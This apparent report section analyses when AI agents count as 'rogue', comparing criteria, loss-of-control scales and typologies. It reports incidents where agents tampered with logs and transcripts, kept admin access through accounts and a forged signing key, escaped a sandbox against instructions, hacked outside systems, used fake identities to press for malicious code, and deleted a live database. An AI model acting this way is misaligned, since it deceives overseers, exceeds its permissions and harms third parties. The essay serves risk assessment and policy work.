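Goal divergence can weaken monitoring, because an agent pursuing something its deployer would reject has a reason to conceal it. Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving agents include agents altering records, hiding a change to a program's code and mislabelling a transcript. Wijk and colleagues found that tampering with transcripts and logs was one of three projects that together made up most of the activity on the agents' message board in the day or so before the attack on Hugging Face.

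Goal divergence can also make recall harder. In late June, agents that had taken over OpenAI's package store created their own user account and installed add-ons that let them keep running commands there. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a digital signing key and forging code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems the next day, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented the 19 July access, because the later agents needed only the key and code.

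The influence can also run the other way. If nobody notices an agent cheating in training, the training may reward the cheating and so teach the agent to cheat more. OpenAI trained its research model while agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. After OpenAI closed the board, agents running on that model found a new way to set one up. This is what one would expect if they had learned to do so in training, but it doesn't prove that they did.

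Losing an owner can start a similar chain. If nobody is responsible for an agent, probably nobody will read its logs, which makes it hard to know how many copies there are. The agent is then harder to recall, even if it does nothing to prevent recall.

These links affect the expected harm. Suppose one agent in 100 has diverged goals and does 10 units of harm a day, and one agent in 100 runs for ten years while the others stop after 0.2 days. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected harm averages about 3.7 units per agent. If the agent with diverged goals is always the one that keeps running, the average is 365 units. An assessor who measured how common each trait was, but not how often they occurred together, could underestimate the harm by a factor of about 100.

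### Recall, goal divergence or both

Recall's main advantage is that people can use it without knowing why an agent has become harmful. A deployer that can stop every copy within an hour limits the damage whether the cause is a badly specified task, a hijacking or a hidden goal. The deployer can also check in advance much of what recall requires, whereas it may never be sure of an agent's goals. People can retrain or replace an agent they still control, but they have few options with one they can't reach. If the concern is harm that continues for years, recall is the best single criterion.

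Goal divergence has a better record on the incidents so far, none of which involved an agent beyond recall. It also matters more for agents that can do great damage at once. More capable agents may do more harm before a person can read an alert, which makes the ability to switch them off afterwards less useful. Goal divergence also often comes before an agent is beyond recall. An agent with no aim or method that its deployer would reject has little reason to falsify its records or make itself hard to remove, unless the deployer wants it to. An agent that can be recalled today may make itself much harder to recall within a week.

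Under the formula, expected harm is highest when an agent's goals have diverged and nobody can recall it, but requiring both conditions would be a mistake because no incident in the table meets both. Requiring either one would cover at least six of the seven incidents, but it would also cover the harmless weather agent and every agent that has ever cheated on a task.

A better combination would estimate both how likely an agent is to do harm and how long it would take to stop the agent, with each counting for more when the other is high. This would measure danger by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The estimate would also have to include how much damage the agent could do each day and in a single step, which none of the five criteria measures. A company with hundreds of agents may find it easiest to start with potential damage, because it can list what each agent has permission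 to delete, spend or send before it knows anything about the agent's goals.

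## Should "rogue" be a yes-or-no label or a range on a scale?

Danger is estimated by degree, while "rogue" is a yes-or-no label, and both are useful. A company needs a ranking to choose which of its agents to examine first. The person on duty has to either shut an agent down or leave it running, so they need a rule for deciding between the two.

### Criteria that come in degrees

Whether anyone can identify an agent's owner is a matter of degree, as it was with MJ Rathbun, and so are the other four criteria. A monitor may read every action or one in a thousand, immediately or a month later. A recall may remove most copies of a program but not all, as the FBI's operation against Coreflood did. An agent may resist shutdown in one run in a hundred or in most runs. Goal divergence can range from deleting a file to attacking a company.

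Agents also move along these ranges, often with no obvious moment when they cross a line. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) imagine a defence ministry that lets an AI agent run its supply chains. The agent starts to reroute supplies according to its own view of the threats, and its explanations satisfy its overseers. After six months, the ministry depends on it so heavily that overruling it would disrupt operations. When fighting breaks out, forward positions are short of supplies. The ministry has lost control by then, but any date chosen for the loss would be arbitrary.

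### Three existing scales

The most developed scales grade loss of control, where an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. They don't grade rogue agents as such, but designing them involves the same problem of where to draw lines.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, built their scale from the literature. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They judge a scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. To interrupt the harm, people must stop the AI from doing more and also halt whatever it has already set in motion. The result is three degrees:

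- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as anything can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion of damage. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They convert damage into a score from 0 to 100:

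*score* = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

One dollar scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62, and $550 trillion, their figure for the top of the scale, scores 100. Each extra point means about 40 per cent more damage. Knight Capital's loss of $440 million would score 59, so an AI agent that lost the same amount would count as a deviation. But the same 2011 assessment set the threshold at $100 million for earthquakes and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If Stix and colleagues had used that threshold, the loss would have been well above it.

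They had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the damage estimate for both axes of their chart. They think persistence and severity are nearly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. But an agent that posts weather forecasts from thousands of forgotten machines would be extremely persistent and completely harmless. It would fit none of the categories, because it is too hard to contain to count as a deviation and the others all require some harm.

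Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. The least costly would do $30 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover anything that has happened so far, such as OpenAI's agent Operator buying something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The inference seems weak because people who write scenarios have little reason to describe a small one in detail. Stix and colleagues still accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

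The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrowed its method from intelligence agencies, which look for signs of a coming threat. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on how many signs people have observed and where.

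| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across real incidents, two or more signs in one system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm. Or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
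| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale |

The level is like a national terrorism alert in that it describes the general situation more than it describes any one agent. If ten agents in ten companies make the same kind of unauthorised purchase, the first may put the level at 2 and the tenth may raise it to 3, even though the tenth agent is no worse than the first.

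Bollinger and colleagues place loss of control on a spectrum that combines severity with temporality, meaning whether control fails suddenly or gradually. Earlier work on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or doesn't. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a chatbot getting round a safety rule and a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown can both count as loss of control, yet need very different responses. They don't put numbers on the spectrum, but they describe two cases on it. One is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power and money. The other is an agent that misuses access its institution gave it, like the one in the defence ministry. This second case requires only abilities that AI already has.

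They also treat control as a property of the whole arrangement around a model, including the people. As an agent proves useful, its overseers tend to check its work less carefully, so the agent can move along the spectrum without changing.

### One agent on all three scales

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident from its tests of agents' hacking abilities. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the usual safeguards against misuse. An agent running on Claude tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. In AISI's account, which Techdirt quotes, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the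 code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

For Stix and colleagues this would be a minor deviation. If it wasted $100,000 of people's time, it would score 34.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the AISI incident at Level 2, together with the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's test intrusions, because all of them reached real systems and shared one sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. But the institute also found deception and manipulation in the AISI incident. That makes three signs in a single case, which its schema lists under Level 4. The incident belongs at Level 4 if the semicolons in that entry mean "or", but not if they mean "and", since it wasn't widespread and did no measurable harm.

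The incident is sudden and mild on Bollinger and colleagues' spectrum. It is closer to the case of the power-seeking agent than to that of the agent in the ministry, though the tested agent hadn't escaped and AISI could presumably have ended the test at any time.

The scales disagree because Stix and colleagues measure damage, so a failed attack counts for little, while IST counts behaviour, so a failed attack can count as much as a successful one. Criminal courts similarly tend to punish attempted murder severely even when nobody is hurt. The IST approach is more useful for predicting what an agent might do next, but it is nearly useless for deciding how much disaster relief to send.

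### The case for a label

A duty to report incidents needs a yes-or-no cut-off, because a company has to either report an incident or not. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The cut-off for a duty like this also needs to exclude most incidents. The journalist Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. A regulator that received a report on each of them would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

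Agreeing on a cut-off in advance also guards against wishful thinking. In June 2026 the people on call at OpenAI saw no need to stop a test run in which agents had set up their own message board. If a rule had required them to end any run in which test agents opened an unauthorised channel to each other, they would have stopped it without having to judge how serious the message board was.

The right cut-off for calling an agent rogue depends on what action the label triggers. Suppose a dental practice's reminder agent has an expected harm of £500. Investigating the problem would cost £100 and prevent most of the harm, so it is worthwhile, but shutting the agent down would cost £2,000 in lost bookings, which is more than the expected harm. If the expected harm were £5,000, shutting it down would be worthwhile too. The practice can therefore use the same estimate for two labels, "investigate"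 and "stop", with different cut-offs. If it used only the label "rogue" for both actions, it would either shut the agent down too early or investigate too late.

Cut-offs can also come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale. Cut-offs also don't help if people fail to detect that a system has crossed them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities.

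### What a cut-off discards

Oceanographers apply the word "rogue" to waves, whose heights vary continuously. By convention, a rogue wave is one more than about twice the significant wave height, which is the average height of the highest third of the waves around it. Waves don't change in kind at that height. In the simplest model of wave heights, the chance that a wave exceeds *k* times the significant height is e^(−2*k*²). About one wave in 3,000 is more than twice the significant height, and about one in 16,000 is more than 2.2 times, which is another common cut-off. Raising the cut-off by a tenth therefore means that about a fifth as many waves count as rogue, even though the waves are the same.

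The label "rogue wave" applies equally to waves of 2.01 and 3 times the significant height, but not to a wave of 1.99 times that height. It also doesn't depend on absolute size. A 4.5-metre wave is rogue where the significant height is 2 metres, but a 20-metre wave isn't rogue in a storm where the significant height is 12 metres, even though it would usually be more dangerous.

People also often judge agents relative to their surroundings. An agent that sends one unauthorised email stands out in a dental practice, while an agent that scans thousands of computers may seem ordinary among other agents that a laboratory has told to hack something.

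Replacing a danger score with a yes-or-no label loses information, and how much depends on where the cut-off is. Suppose agents' scores follow a bell curve and harm tends to rise in a straight line with the score. A label that divides the agents in half then explains about 64 per cent as much of the variation in harm as the score does, while a label that flags only the top 1 per cent explains about 7 per cent as much. Real harm is probably concentrated among the most dangerous agents, in which case a high cut-off would lose less than this.

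Measurement error is most likely to change an agent's label when its true score is near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50, an agent's true score is 48 and assessments have a typical error of 5 points, about one assessment in three will wrongly label it rogue. Readers can tell that the case was close only if they see the score. A company that knows the cut-off may also put more effort into lowering an agent's score from 51 to 49 than into fixing one that scores 90.

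### Can five ratings go on one line?

One agent is clearly more rogue than another if it rates at least as high on all five criteria and higher on at least one. If the ratings are independent and ties are rare, the chance that two randomly chosen agents can be ranked this way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16. In practice the ratings are linked, since an agent without an owner is probably unmonitored as well, so more pairs can be ranked than this. Many pairs still can't be ranked without judging which criteria matter more.

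The table rates four agents from 0, where a criterion doesn't apply at all, to 4, where it applies fully. The ratings are illustrative.

| Agent | No known owner | Unmonitored | Beyond recall | Resists shutdown | Goals diverge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned weather agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Agent that hides its aim and disables its off switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
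| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Fraudster's obedient agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weather agent has the highest total and does the least harm. Giving more weight to resistance and goals would help, but the ranking then depends on the weights chosen. The weather agent still scores higher than the Hugging Face agents, 12 to 11, if those two criteria count double, but it scores lower, 12 to 15, if they count triple. No evidence so far shows which weights are right. A total also lets a good rating on one criterion offset a terrible one on another.

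A profile avoids this by leaving the five ratings as they are. It is also more useful to whoever has to fix the problem, because each high rating calls for a different remedy, such as finding out which machines the weather agent runs on, or installing a switch that the agent with the disabled off switch can't reach. But the person on duty can't tell from five numbers whether to act, and busy people will probably add them up anyway.

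The fraudster's agent scores 0 by any method, so a profile meant to measure danger would need a sixth column for how much damage an agent can do.

### When enough marks suffice

A cluster concept applies to anything that has enough of the features on a list, with no single feature required. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression in roughly this way. A patient must have at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom.

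A similar rule for agents might require ratings of 2 or more on at least two criteria. By this rule, the first three agents in the table, including the weather agent, would be rogue. Adding a core requirement, that one of the two criteria must be shutdown resistance or goal divergence, would exclude the weather agent and keep the other two. The results would probably match what most people expect, but the requirement assumes that what an agent does matters more than the arrangements around it. Someone most concerned about agents that nobody can recall would choose a different core requirement.

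PocketOS's coding agent would be a borderline case. Its goals clearly diverged when it erased a live database, but whether it had a second mark of a rogue agent depends on how closely anyone was monitoring it. It seems odd for the agent's classification to depend on how closely it was watched.

IST's Levels 3 and 4 also count signs. Another weakness of such rules is that they can make evidence look more varied than it is. The AISI agent's deception, manipulation and acquisition of resources would count as three signs, though all were parts of one plan to get one piece of code approved. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, requires only one sign. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists several kinds of behaviour joined by "or", among them acting contrary to instructions, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown.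 Read literally, the definition would cover a single instance of cheating on a test.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts what agents do into four types instead of grading the agents: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that the first two had already happened, while the other two were hypothetical but perhaps near.

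Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do this constantly. Sourbut puts the cost of such attacks at trillions of dollars a year but still thinks the problem is largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to contain the agent. As their names suggest, full escape would put an agent beyond its developer's reach, and infiltration would mean an agent working against an organisation from inside.

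Agents don't have to progress through the four types in order. Claude broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests without having to break out, because the test machines were online by mistake. An internal OpenAI model broke out without breaking into an organisation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running, so that it could post a proposed code change publicly on GitHub. Its instructions explicitly told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agents that attacked Hugging Face both broke out and broke in. An agent might infiltrate an organisation without doing either, if the organisation had given it access.

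Sourbut worries that people who use one word for all four types will misunderstand each other, overreacting to some incidents and underreacting to others. Distinguishing the types also makes it clearer who has to fix what. After a break-in, the victim has to repair the weakness that let the agent in. After a breakout, the developer has to repair the sandbox, even if the agent did no harm outside it.

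### Objections to the word

Some critics would drop the word "rogue". Higgins objects that it implies an agent has independently decided to do something prohibited, when AI can't think for itself or act independently. Higgins was writing about OpenAI agents that had accessed Australian and US government databases. OpenAI had told the agents to collect data. They turned to hacking when the websites proved difficult, and nobody appeared to have forbidden it. Higgins thinks telling them not to hack would have been an easy solution.

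Bollinger and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that AI safety researchers describe models in mental terms that go beyond the evidence, much as some scientists in the 1970s overstated apes' language abilities. Bollinger's team still describes agents as "pursuing goals" and "evading detection" because these terms are convenient, but makes no claim about machine minds.

The other main objection is that the word shifts blame away from companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) groups "going rogue" with "escape" and "hallucinate" as human-sounding terms for a product's failures. It argues that these terms suit AI companies, because people who believe agents act autonomously will be less inclined to hold humans responsible. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, says that OpenAI encouraged this by reporting on the Hugging Face incident as though its models were the main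 actors. Newport blames the companies, and calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run for days with no attempt to monitor it.

The objection about blame is the stronger of the two, because OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face attack and a headline about rogue AI leaves them out. But the word doesn't have to excuse anyone. Banks have long used the term "rogue trader", presumably so that people would blame the trader, but in 2012 Britain's financial regulator still fined UBS £29.7 million for weak controls that let one trader, Kweku Adoboli, lose $2.3 billion.

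Higgins may be right that nobody had forbidden the agents to hack government databases. But other agents have ignored explicit prohibitions, including the OpenAI model that posted to GitHub and the agents in the Hugging Face incident, whose instructions ruled out the methods they used. The reply that they only obeyed therefore fails, and telling agents not to hack is sensible but not a complete solution.

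People don't take "rogue wave" to mean that the wave has rebelled. They are more likely to misread "rogue agent" that way, because AI agents write in the first person and give reasons for what they do. Writers who call an agent rogue should probably say that the word doesn't imply malice.

Critics of the word "rogue" can still take the problem seriously. In one headline, Techdirt denies that agents are going rogue and reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, is sceptical of the "rogue" narrative but thinks people may eventually regard the incidents as the moment when businesses had to start treating AI risk as a practical problem. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, thinks AI systems that hack on their own, without malice,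 could be more destabilising than people who hack with AI's help.

### What the word still picks out

The obvious replacements for "rogue" all leave something out. "Malfunction" suggests something has broken, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working extremely well. "Security breach" doesn't distinguish their attack from one a criminal ordered. "Negligence" fairly describes how some companies ran their tests, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the same agent would do on another company's computers.

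"Rogue" can still usefully describe an agent that competently does something serious that its deployer didn't order and would not accept. This definition has no sharp lower limit, but it is narrower than the goal criterion because it leaves out trivial cheating. It also leaves out the weather agent, which is better called "abandoned", and the fraudster's agent, which is better called "criminal".

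The distinction matters to whoever is under attack. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) recall that the Hugging Face break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. Criminals know what they are doing and won't stop just because the victim asks. But a company whose agent has gone rogue may not know that it is responsible, as OpenAI didn't at first, and will probably stop the attack as soon as someone tells it.
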